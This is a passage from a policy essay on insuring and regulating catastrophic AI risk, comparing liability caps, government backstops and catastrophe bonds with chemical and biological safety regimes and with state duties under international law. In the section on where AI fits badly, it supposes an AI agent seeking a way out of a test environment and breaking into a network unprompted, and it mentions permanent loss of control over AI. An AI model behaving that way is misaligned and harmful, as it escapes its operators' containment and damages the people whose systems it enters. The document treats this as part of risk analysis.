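Trout has proposed a similar scheme for AI disasters and near misses. The developer's liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. It would also be exclusive, so they could sue only the developer. Liability would be capped, and the developer would have to carry insurance up to the cap.

Each feature makes the risk easier to insure. Under strict liability, the insurer has to estimate how likely an accident is, but not how a jury will judge the developer's conduct. Exclusive liability means only one company needs cover for each disaster, instead of thousands of deployers buying overlapping policies. Because liability is limited, the insurer knows the most it could lose. Including near misses would give insurers some claims to learn from before a catastrophe.

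However, exclusive liability gives deployers less reason to prevent harm, because nobody can sue them. They often can prevent it, for example by limiting what an agent can access. An AI version could let the developer or its insurer recover money from a reckless deployer, while victims would still have only one company to deal with.

A cap on liability leaves open who pays for harm above the cap. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure that harm and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. If a model had a 0.1% chance a year of causing $500 billion of uninsured harm, the fee would be $500 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would save the developer $250 million a year, even if no disaster ever happened. Because the fee, like a tax, would be collected in advance, it would give even a developer that couldn't pay for a disaster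 a reason to reduce its risk.

Nobody can look up that 0.1%, so Trout would survey experts, including the developers. He would score their answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which experts give their own estimate and also predict what the others will say. They earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, so in theory they do best by answering honestly. Some of the fees would go back to the industry to pay for safety research, and the government would add more public money to projects that many developers contribute to.

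Trout argues that this would need less litigation than Weil's plan to charge for near misses, and would make it clearer to developers which risks to reduce. But his argument depends on the government pricing the risk accurately. If the experts said 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the fee would fall from $500 million to $50 million, and the precaution would save only $25 million. Experts may not know enough to estimate the risk accurately, even if a scoring rule encourages them to report what they believe.

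### Terrorism cover, catastrophe bonds and sharing among developers

The US terrorism insurance programme is a government backstop that doesn't charge insurers in advance. After paying $32.5 billion for the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers largely stopped covering terrorism, and building projects stalled because banks wouldn't lend without that cover. Congress responded in 2002 by requiring insurers to offer terrorism cover and promising to share large losses. Under the current rules, each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its yearly premiums for the types of insurance involved. The government pays 80% of the rest, until total losses for the year reach $100 billion, and can later recover some of its money through a surcharge on policyholders.

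This kept cover available, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that in practice it works as a subsidy. It has also proved hard to end. Congress created it for three years, but it was still running in 2026 and due to expire at the end of 2027. Hemenway (2026), in *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*, reports that the House voted on 8 December 2026 to extend it until 2034. The Senate had already passed the bill unanimously in September, so it went to the president to sign.

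Catastrophe bonds bring in money from investors instead of taxpayers. An insurer sells a bond, puts the money in a safe account and pays investors high interest. If a disaster meets the bond's terms, the insurer keeps some or all of the money to pay claims. The cash is set aside in advance, so it is still available if anyone later goes bankrupt. Investors like these bonds partly because an earthquake rarely coincides with a stock market crash, but an AI disaster might cause one. The market for digital risks is also young. The insurer Beazley sold the first bond for cyberattacks in 2023 and raised $45 million.

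Benjamin Gil Friedman's Lawfare proposal, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), would make frontier AI developers cover damages that the responsible developer can't pay. Riskier developers would owe a larger share. The nuclear industry has a similar shared layer of coverage, but each reactor owes the same amount however well its operator runs it. Developers know far more about each other's technology than an insurer does, so the threat of a shared bill might lead them to agree on standards and put pressure on a reckless competitor. They might also use the standards to keep new companies out, and a careful developer could reasonably object to paying for a rival it had no power to stop. The proposal would work best if developers could inspect each other or appoint someone to do it.

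All these schemes need a precise definition of the event that triggers payment. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion because they considered the attack an act of war. The two sides settled only in January 2024. CSIS recommends that a law creating an AI backstop define the type of failure, the size of loss and the official who decides whether both conditions are met.

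### Dividing a $60 billion loss

Suppose a flaw in one developer's model lets criminals disrupt payments around the world, causing $60 billion of damage. The developer is worth $20 billion and has $300 million of insurance. It is one of five frontier developers of similar size.

The table shows who would pay with no scheme, with a scheme that used the nuclear amounts, and with an invented AI scheme. The AI scheme's $500 million of insurance and $20 billion pool are close to the amounts CSIS suggests. In both schemes the developer also pays its share of the pool.

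| Source of payment | No scheme | Nuclear amounts | AI scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible developer, before any pool | $20bn | $0 | $1bn |
| Its insurer | $0.3bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Pool paid for by all developers | $0 | $15.8bn | $20bn |
| Catastrophe bonds | $0 | $0 | $1.5bn |
| Guaranteed by the government | $0 | $0 | $37bn |
| Unpaid unless the government decides to help | $39.7bn | $43.7bn | $0 |

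Victims would receive slightly less under the nuclear amounts than with no scheme, because the cap on liability protects most of the responsible developer's $20 billion. They might still prefer the nuclear scheme because they would get the money sooner and wouldn't have to win a lawsuit. The AI scheme pays them in full, but the government provides more than 60% of the money.

### Whether a backstop subsidises danger

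The usual objection to caps and backstops is that they make disasters cheaper for the companies that cause them. In the AI scheme above, the responsible developer pays $1 billion directly and $4 billion for its one-fifth share of the pool. That totals $5 billion, compared with $20 billion without the scheme.

A precaution that would cut the chance of this disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $60 million to society (0.1% of $60 billion). It is worth $20 million to the developer with no scheme but only $5 million under the government's AI scheme, so the scheme would lead the developer to take less care.

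The government could reverse this by charging for its cover according to risk. If it lowered its fee to reflect the precaution, the developer would save another $37 million, and its insurer and bondholders could charge $2 million less. The precaution would then be worth $44 million to the developer. The other four developers would gain the remaining $16 million, because they would be less likely to have to pay into the pool. If the pool also charged its members by risk, the precaution would be worth the full $60 million to the developer. But if the government set its fee by the developer's size, as it might for simplicity, the $37 million saving would disappear.

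A government could also offer a backstop without capping liability, by paying victims straight away and then pursuing the responsible developer for its remaining $15 billion. This would cut the public's share from $37 billion to $22 billion and leave the developer with as much to lose as before. The main argument for a cap is that investors and insurers might otherwise stay away. That was a serious problem for nuclear power in 1957, but investors have invested heavily in AI without a cap.

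Trout answers the objection by arguing that governments already insure AI disasters without charging for it. After a large enough disaster, the public will pay for hospitals, emergency relief and repairs whatever the law requires, and developers can take risks knowing this. An explicit backstop would at least let the government collect fees and set conditions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests security and transparency requirements, and notes that the nuclear scheme has earned the US government a modest profit.

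The reply is right about victims but weaker about shareholders, because a government can rescue the public after a disaster and still let the company go bankrupt. A scheme with a cap guarantees in advance that the company's owners will keep most of their money, so it can be a bigger subsidy than the informal promise it replaces. Developers would also lobby for lower fees every year, while taxpayers would notice the difference only after a disaster.

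It therefore makes sense to offer a backstop only to developers that pay for it according to their risk and let an independent party check their precautions. CSIS proposes preparing the backstop but waiting for incident data before putting it into effect, because Congress can't sensibly set the amounts without that data. If a disaster comes first, however, the government would have to improvise, as it did after September 11.

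### Losses that no layer can hold

Governments can borrow and tax, so they can carry much larger losses than insurers can. The US federal government could easily afford a $37 billion bill, but $5 trillion is about as much as it collects in a year. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States around $16 trillion, and an engineered pandemic could be worse.

Compensation makes little sense at that scale, because if a disaster has hurt nearly everyone in a country, the taxpayers who fund the payments are the same people who receive them. The government can still move money from those who lost little to those who lost a lot, but this doesn't reduce the country's total loss.

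A fee could still do some good here, because the developer pays it before anything happens. Trout designed his public insurance partly for risks to human survival, including a permanent loss of control over AI, after which there might be nobody left to make a claim. The fee would then in effect be a tax on danger, and Weil's objection to such taxes fully applies. A government that finds the danger too great should forbid the release, even if the developer offers to pay.

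## How chemical and biological risks are divided between firms and states

Governments have long supervised industries that could kill thousands of people at once. Chemical plants and biological laboratories are among the closest precedents for AI. Much of what they handle is dual-use, meaning useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes. The law divides the work of managing these risks between firms and governments differently for accidents and for attacks.

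### A leak from a chemical plant

Phosgene is a poisonous gas that armies used in the First World War. Chemical companies now make it in bulk because they need it to make many plastics, including mattress foam and the hard plastic in safety glasses.

A company that uses phosgene has to keep it from leaking. In the United States, the Risk Management Program of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers sites that hold more than 500 pounds of it. The owner must work out how far a cloud of gas could spread in the worst case, maintain the equipment, train the staff and send the EPA an updated plan at least every five years. The European Union's equivalent is the Seveso directive, named after an Italian town that a factory contaminated with dioxin in 1976. It covers sites that hold at least 300 kilograms of phosgene. At sites with 750 kilograms or more, the owner must also write a detailed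 safety report, and inspectors normally visit every year.

Under both sets of rules, the owner is responsible for prevention and has some freedom to choose the precautions. This fits the first test, since the people who run a plant know which valves are wearing out and can replace them more cheaply than anyone else. Government inspectors verify the work. If gas escapes, the owner and the local fire service both respond.

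The owner also pays for most of the damage. Under the American Superfund law of 1980, a company must pay to clean up a hazardous spill at its site even if it took reasonable care. Injured neighbours can also sue. But a disaster can cost far more than the owner pays. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Indian government sought about $3 billion from the American parent company, Union Carbide, and settled for $470 million in 1989. Survivors and Indian taxpayers bore much of the remaining cost.

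### When the same chemical is a weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with deliberate use. The 193 countries that have joined it promise never to make, keep or use chemical weapons and to destroy any they own. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student diplomats, reports that governments had declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes by August 2025. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

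WFUNA explains that under the treaty, any chemical intended for use as a weapon is a chemical weapon, even if it is on none of the treaty's lists. A plastics factory can therefore legally hold a tonne of phosgene that would be a weapon if an army put it in shells. Chlorine isn't on the lists, because so many businesses use it for purposes such as cleaning drinking water. Syrian government forces still broke the treaty when they dropped cylinders of it on towns during the civil war.

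The type and amount of a chemical must also fit the peaceful purpose. A company that kept a hundred times as much phosgene as its factory could ever use would have to explain why.

This definition prevents anyone from getting around the treaty by inventing a new poison. But inspectors can't see what a chemical is intended for, so they need another way to choose which factories to look at. The treaty therefore has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and a fourth group for ordinary products.

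| Group | What it contains | When a government must declare a site |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use | Almost any production |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with some industrial uses, such as in inks | Above 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, including phosgene | Above 30 tonnes a year |
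| Other organic chemicals | Ordinary products such as solvents | Above 200 tonnes a year |

The weapons treaty sets higher thresholds for chemicals with more legitimate use, and its thresholds are much higher than the thresholds in accident rules. An American plant comes under the EPA's rules if it holds a quarter of a tonne of phosgene, because releasing that much could kill people nearby. It comes under the treaty's rules only if it makes 30 tonnes a year.

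### How the treaty reaches a private factory

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, so each must pass its duties on to companies through domestic law. Britain did this with the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which, according to UK government guidance, empowers a national authority in the energy department to carry out the treaty. This office collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Anyone who makes, keeps or uses certain very toxic chemicals also needs a licence.

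The office then turns the reports into a national declaration. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains that the declaration draws on figures from companies, universities and government bodies. The declaration goes to the treaty's enforcement body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check some of the sites.

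A phosgene plant can be inspected once its site makes more than 200 tonnes a year, and it gets five days' notice. India's National Authority CWC notes that a Schedule 1 facility may get only 24 hours. Inspectors compare the phosgene plant with its declaration and check that it isn't making anything on Schedule 1. India received 22 of these visits in 2023 and had received 383 in total by June 2024. Diplomat Magazine (2015) reported that the OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection worldwide in August 2015.

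Most of the reporting that states do on chemicals is routine. The OPCW (2026) lists 66 countries that reported their 2025 chemical activities by the March 2026 deadline, and six more that reported on time that they had none. Only 24 countries have declared Schedule 1 facilities, and the OPCW (2025) found that 21 of them had filed their plans for 2026.

However, the system mainly checks what governments declare, which can be incomplete. In January 2026 inspectors visited a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 cylinders that Syria had never declared. The OPCW (2026) learned about them by interviewing chemical weapons experts from Syria's former national authority, the office that had been responsible for the country's declarations. Samples from another site contained signs of nerve agents. Routine inspections of plastics factories would not have found the cylinders or the signs of nerve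 agents.

The treaty has a stronger tool, which the OPCW calls a "challenge inspection." It lets one member country demand a search of a suspicious site in another. No government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing and might invite a demand in return.

### What happened when an American security programme lapsed

Terrorists could also steal chemicals from a factory or blow one up. From 2007, the United States guarded against both with the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 study by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes the programme and what happened after it ended.

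About 45,000 American facilities made, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) classed about 3,200 as high-risk. Their owners had to write security plans that met 18 standards for things like fences, access control and cybersecurity. CISA's inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order an owner to fix problems. Owners also had to have their staff checked against the government's terrorist watchlist.

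The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023 despite little opposition in Congress. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported that the House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. A year later, supporters tried to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, but a House committee kept the renewal from reaching a vote, according to HSToday. Congress still hadn't restored the programme when GAO reported in September 2026.

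Owners now decide for themselves how much security they need. They can keep their fences and guards, but they can't check people against the watchlist, which GAO calls "an inherently governmental function". CISA had been checking about 500,000 people continuously, for around $500,000 a year. Over the life of the programme, it found 13 who were on the watchlist.

CISA also can't tell which sites have become high-risk, because companies no longer have to report their chemicals. It offers a voluntary programme called ChemLock, but the number of staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between 2024 and 2025, and most on-site assessments stopped. Company representatives told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. One recalled a CISA contact who had brought together firefighters, police and the neighbouring railway after an illegal campfire spread to the company's fence.

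GAO recommended giving companies a voluntary way to have their staff vetted. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, disagreed, partly because the legal framework for vetting had expired with CFATS.

It is hard to say how much the lapse has increased the danger. CISA has never assessed its effects and no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that auditors could use. GAO spoke to only six companies, and being on a watchlist doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack. But the department estimates that 89 million people live or work within two miles of a facility with high-risk chemicals. Earthjustice, a law group that campaigns for stricter rules, says in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* that chemical disasters threaten more than 175 million Americans.

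### Laboratories, listed germs and dangerous research

A biological laboratory has to contain its germs, much as a chemical plant has to contain its gas. Laboratories work at four biosafety levels, from open benches for harmless microbes to airtight suits for Ebola. A committee at the institution usually reviews riskier experiments. The United States has no single biosafety law for all private laboratories, and many of its biosafety requirements are conditions of federal grants.

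Compensation works less well when a pathogen escapes than when a chemical spills. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which infects cattle, escaped from a site in southern England that a government-funded institute shared with the vaccine company Merial. Investigators blamed leaking drains. The parties had known the drains needed work but had not agreed how to pay for it. Farmers with healthy animals then lost money because the government restricted the movement of livestock. Some sued, but in 2009 the High Court rejected their claims because their losses were purely financial.

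Governments go beyond general safety rules for the most dangerous germs and toxins. The US Federal Select Agent Program covers several dozen, including anthrax and Ebola. Any public or private laboratory that wants to keep one must register with the government, accept inspections and report any theft, loss or release. The FBI also runs background checks on everyone who will have access, a kind of screening that chemical plants lost in 2023.

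A list of germs can't cover everything, because a scientist might make an unlisted germ more dangerous. In July 2026 the United States replaced research oversight based on a limited list of germs with a test based on what the research could lead to (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that would, for example, make a germ spread more easily or resist treatment, if the results could seriously harm society.

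A scientist who applies for federal money must state in writing whether her project might fall under the ban. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at her institution weighs the risks and benefits with her. An independent national body then advises the funding agency, within 90 days if possible. That body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said the ban didn't apply to their projects.

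If a project unexpectedly turns dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognise and report the danger can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. This penalty reduces the temptation to avoid looking for danger, a temptation Ramakrishnan fears liability creates for AI developers.

Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that some infectious disease experts think the policy could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks. In the Hand formula, the burden of this precaution would include any vaccines and treatments it kept scientists from discovering.

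The policy also has a gap, because the U.S. government can withhold its own money but, according to the policy, would need further legislation to stop privately funded research. The policy only strongly encourages companies without federal grants to follow similar procedures. It also does not ban work done purely on computers, unless that work involves certain foreign organisations or people. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials will monitor the use of AI in biology instead.

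### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also defines weapons by purpose. Members may keep germs for peaceful uses such as making vaccines, but only in types and amounts that fit those uses.

Unlike the chemical treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. Governments are supposed to exchange yearly forms about their laboratories, but many don't send them and nobody checks the answers. The convention has only a few permanent staff, while the OPCW, which oversees the chemical treaty, employs around 500. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

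The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors wouldn't catch cheats and might expose companies' trade secrets. The first objection had some merit. Equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and a few cells can grow into a large supply, so inspectors learn much less from measuring quantities than they do at a chemical plant.

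### How DNA companies screen orders

Without international inspectors, much of the defence against biological weapons depends on firms. Many researchers now buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In 2002 scientists showed that they could build poliovirus chemically. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that DNA companies could use screening software voluntarily by the middle of that decade. Federal guidance followed, and *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), recommends that suppliers verify that buyers of dangerous sequences are legitimate and that everyone keep records of such transfers.

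On 5 November 2026 the White House turned much of this into a requirement for scientists who use federal money. They will have to buy from approved suppliers, which must do the following:

1. Verify who the customer is.
2. Send every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of genetic code) to a screening service, which compares it with a list of sequences linked to dangerous germs and toxins.
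3. Investigate any match. The customer may be a vaccine researcher with a good reason for the order, or the match may be a false alarm.
4. Report concerns that they can't resolve. The screening service also reports flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.
5. Keep records for at least eight years.

The government also has a role. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from a company that trains researchers, explains that the standards agency NIST will test the screening services, while the health department publishes the list of approved suppliers. Under the previous rules, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* adds that NIST will also run mock attacks on suppliers and screening services. Researchers who break the rules can lose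 federal funding for up to five years, and violations can count against their whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

### Why a careful supplier can lose business

Screening protects the public, but it does little for the customer who pays for it. Suppose a company makes $8 of profit on a typical $100 order and screening costs $4. If the company absorbs the cost, it loses half its profit. If it charges $104, some honest researchers will switch to a cheaper rival that doesn't screen. Anyone with something to hide will switch too, so the company may lose sales without preventing an attack.

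As the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out, the White House policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards. But the policy works through federal grants, so it doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to screen. The policy could also disappear even more easily than CFATS, which was backed by an act of Congress, because NIST's work depends on funding and a future president could change the policy.

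When only some suppliers screen orders, attackers can look for the ones that don't. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, one of which is that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers. If exactly 80% did, and screening caught 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would be caught 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid screening entirely. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

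A law covering every supplier would deal with both the lost sales and the gaps. The main Senate proposal is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January. It would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, explains in *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* that the bill would apply to all suppliers selling to American customers and include audits and mock attacks. AEI also describes two narrower bills. One would have NIST write technical standards, and the other would set up mandatory screening and limit which suppliers federal agencies could buy from.

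The House has its own version, H.R. 10197. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge it with the Senate bill and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

Many of the companies that would have to follow the rules support them. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies have an interest in this because, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) notes, many leading American firms already follow the standards in the Senate bill, so the law would mostly add costs for their competitors.

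That is a reason to watch who writes the details of the law, though it doesn't make the law a bad idea. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator, as one of the risks. She also describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks requiring screening from anyone who sells to Americans could spread it worldwide without a new treaty, because foreign suppliers wouldn't want to lose those customers.

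### Why accidents and attacks go to different parties

| Duty | Toxic chemicals | Dangerous germs |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing accidents | Plant owners, under process-safety rules | Laboratories and their institutions, with government review of the riskiest federally funded research |
| Stopping weapons | Governments, with companies reporting what they make | Governments, with laboratories registering listed germs and DNA companies screening orders |
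| Verifying | Safety regulators, national authorities and the OPCW | National agencies, with no international inspectors |
| Responding | Plant owners and emergency services; police and armed forces after an attack | Laboratories at first, then public health agencies; police after an attack |
| Paying | Plant owners for leaks, as far as they can afford it | Laboratories for some losses, but mostly victims and taxpayers |

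In both fields, whoever runs a site has to prevent accidents there. Governments take the lead against hostile use and require companies to control access to dangerous materials.

Whether harm is accidental or deliberate explains much of how these risks are divided between firms and states. A plant owner can prevent most leaks with good equipment and has a financial reason to do so, because a leak could ruin the business. Attackers look for ways around precautions, and some work for foreign governments. Catching them takes spies, police and secret watchlists, which companies don't have.

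But intent can't fully explain the division. Under CFATS, owners had to build the fences that kept terrorists out, because nobody else could do it as cheaply. The 2026 research policy puts well-meaning scientists under close government supervision, probably because an accident could be so severe. A phosgene leak kills people near the plant, but an escaped pandemic virus could kill millions, and no laboratory could pay for that or insure against it. When liability and insurance both fail, a government has good reason to supervise prevention even if nobody means any harm.

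A factory that makes 200 tonnes of phosgene a year is hard to hide, and inspectors can check its records against its purchases and sales. A biological weapons laboratory might look like any other laboratory. This difference helps explain why only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors, although politics also played a part. Both treaties make governments responsible for stopping weapons, however easy the facilities are to see.

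The number of producers mainly affects where governments put the checks. Governments can supervise DNA suppliers more easily than every laboratory that buys from them. That could change as more laboratories buy benchtop machines that print DNA on site. The November 2026 policy addresses this by putting the check in the machine, which will have to refuse any job that an approved screening service hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified.

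### Where AI fits badly

Frontier AI seems well suited to gatekeeping because only a few developers build the most capable models. Like a DNA supplier, a developer can check its customers, refuse dangerous requests and report suspicious ones. But these measures only work on people who have to go through the developer.

Software is much easier to copy than a chemical. Somebody may notice if a tonne of phosgene is stolen, because it will be missing from the plant. But a developer whose model weights are copied still has them, and the copy can spread around the world within hours. After an open release, nobody controls who can use the model, and users could remove a lock like the one on a benchtop DNA machine.

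AI models also can't be regulated with a weight threshold like 30 tonnes. Some laws instead set a threshold for the amount of computing used to train a model. That is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss more of the dangerous models.

There is also no fixed list of dangerous AI models or requests to check against. The chemical treaty doesn't need a complete list because it covers chemicals according to their purpose, but this works partly because quantities reveal an owner's purpose. A general-purpose model has thousands of purposes, and the wording of a request often doesn't reveal the user's. The 2026 research policy is a better guide because it defines danger by results. A government could similarly decide which models to supervise by testing what they can do, such as whether they can break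 into a well-defended network. It would have to keep repeating the tests because users can give an old model new tools.

The hardest difference to deal with is that an AI system may itself act to cause harm. An AI agent might look for a way out of a test environment, which a chemical such as phosgene can't do. Rules about accidents assume that the hazard won't react to the precautions, and rules about attacks assume that there is a person to watch, deter or arrest. Neither assumption holds when an AI agent breaks into a company's network without being told to.

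In deciding who should prevent such a break-in and who should pay for it, it makes sense to treat it as an accident, because the developer or deployer was running the system and could have contained it. But containment would have to be strong enough to stop an intelligent attacker, and the response would be much more like responding to a crime than to a gas leak.

Germs are a closer comparison to AI than chemicals are, because they copy themselves and can evolve to resist treatment. This is discouraging, because governments have failed for half a century to agree on inspections in biology.

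## Identifying the duties only a government can perform

Some work on AI risk is beyond any company, however rich and careful, because only a government has the power or the right to do it. The fourth test looks for this work by asking five questions about each task:

1. Does it need secret intelligence?
2. Does it need lawful force?
3. Must it bind rivals who would gain by breaking the rule?
4. Does it need agreement with other states?
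5. Does it mean accepting a grave risk on behalf of people who never consented?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, a government has to take on that task, though companies can keep the rest of the work on the same risk.

### How the questions apply to AI

Suppose a foreign spy agency has recruited an engineer at an AI developer. The developer's records look normal, and the only evidence is a message its government intercepted. No company has access to that message. The government then has to decide whether warning the developer is worth the risk of revealing how it got the information.

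Force matters when someone refuses to cooperate. If criminals run a stolen model on rented servers, the cloud company can switch the servers off, but if they own the servers, the police have to seize them. A developer that hacked in to delete the model would probably be committing a crime. Lawful force also includes search warrants and orders to stop a release.

Competition can discourage testing even when nobody is hiding anything. In the earlier example, a developer that tested while a rival launched first was $130 million worse off, so developers would probably break a promise to test. They could sign a contract with penalties, but any of them could refuse to sign, and competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to delay their products. A government can impose the same duty on all of them. To deter violations, the fine would have to exceed $130 million, or $260 million if a violator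 had only a 50% chance of being caught.

However, a national government can't bind companies outside its jurisdiction. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a powerful model, Kimi K3, and then published its weights. No American safety rule could have stopped it. The threat of lost sales can sometimes make foreign companies follow a country's rules without a treaty, as it might with DNA screening, but a company that gives its model away has no sales to lose. Tran observes that governments are tempted to act alone in a sudden crisis, although the danger can also push them to cooperate, as it did when the International Monetary Fund coordinated responses to financial crises.

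Consent matters more for decisions than for practical work. Suppose a developer thinks its next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a tenth of the world's population, an expected toll of about 800,000 deaths. The benefits might be even larger, but the developer can get agreement only from its shareholders and customers. An elected government has a better claim to decide because voters can remove it. But Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a decision made in Washington would still give most of the people at risk no say.

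Carmakers also endanger pedestrians without their consent, but general traffic and safety laws are enough for risks of that size. A government needs to make a specific decision when the harm could be too large for anyone to compensate or reverse.

### Protecting a model from a foreign spy agency

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels, each meant to stop attackers of a certain strength.

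| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies' highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

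A frontier developer can do much of the work of securing its model weights alone. It can keep very few copies of the weights, encrypt them, limit how much data can leave the servers, require two people to approve any access, and screen its staff. No agency could do these things as cheaply, because the developer designs the network and hires the staff.

The Hand formula helps decide how far the developer should go. Suppose a theft would cause $50 billion of harm. Moving from security level 3 to level 4 costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 6% to 2%. That prevents $2 billion of harm a year on average, so the developer ought to pay for it. Reaching level 5 without outside help would cost the developer another $3 billion a year and cut the chance from 2% to 1%. That would prevent only $500 million of harm a year on average, which is less than it would cost. RAND thought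 level 5 would take years of development and help from national security agencies.

A government might cut the remaining risk for much less money, because it already pays people to watch foreign spies. Its help should begin at level 4, since even a routine operation by a spy agency may leave no trace that a company would recognise. The government can check staff against intelligence files, pass on warnings and test the developer's defences with secret techniques. It can also arrest the thieves or impose sanctions on the country that sent them. The developer has to report intrusions promptly, because the government can't normally see inside the developer's network.

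On these figures, a developer with level 4 security has taken reasonable care, even if a spy agency steals from it. Stopping at level 2 falls short of reasonable care, and a developer that does so shouldn't escape liability just because the thief worked for a foreign state.

In distillation, a rival copies a model through its public service by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts that Anthropic found three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages only about 670 exchanges per account, so each one might look like an ordinary customer's. Stout argues that the company providing access is best placed to notice, because it can compare accounts, payments and patterns of questions. Prevention therefore isn't automatically a government's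 job just because the culprit is foreign, although sanctions against the culprit still require a government.

### What international law asks of governments

International law mostly regulates states, so it affects an AI company through the government of the country where the company operates. That government may have three duties to other countries.

One of these duties is due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop people on its territory from seriously harming other countries. The classic case concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail in Canada, whose fumes damaged farms across the border in Washington State. In 1938 an international tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 for several years of damage, and in 1941 it ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind.

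The duty is to make a reasonable effort, so a government doesn't break it every time something goes wrong. If an American company's AI agent broke into French hospitals without warning, the United States would not necessarily be at fault. If American officials knew about the break-ins and let them continue, France would have a good case. It might also have one if Congress had never given officials any power to intervene. But the United States and Britain have questioned whether international law yet imposes such a binding duty in cyberspace, while France and Germany accept that it does.

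Governments are also responsible for their own conduct. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state's conduct includes the acts of private companies that follow its instructions or work under its direction or control. If an army hired a developer to attack a foreign power grid with an AI agent, the army's government would be responsible for the damage as if soldiers had caused it. Funding a developer or licensing its model would not normally make a government responsible for the developer's acts, so a government that approves a model doesn't take over the developer's liability for it.

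The 1972 Space Liability Convention is much stricter. A country that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if everyone was careful. The rule also covers private rockets launched from the country's territory. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million.

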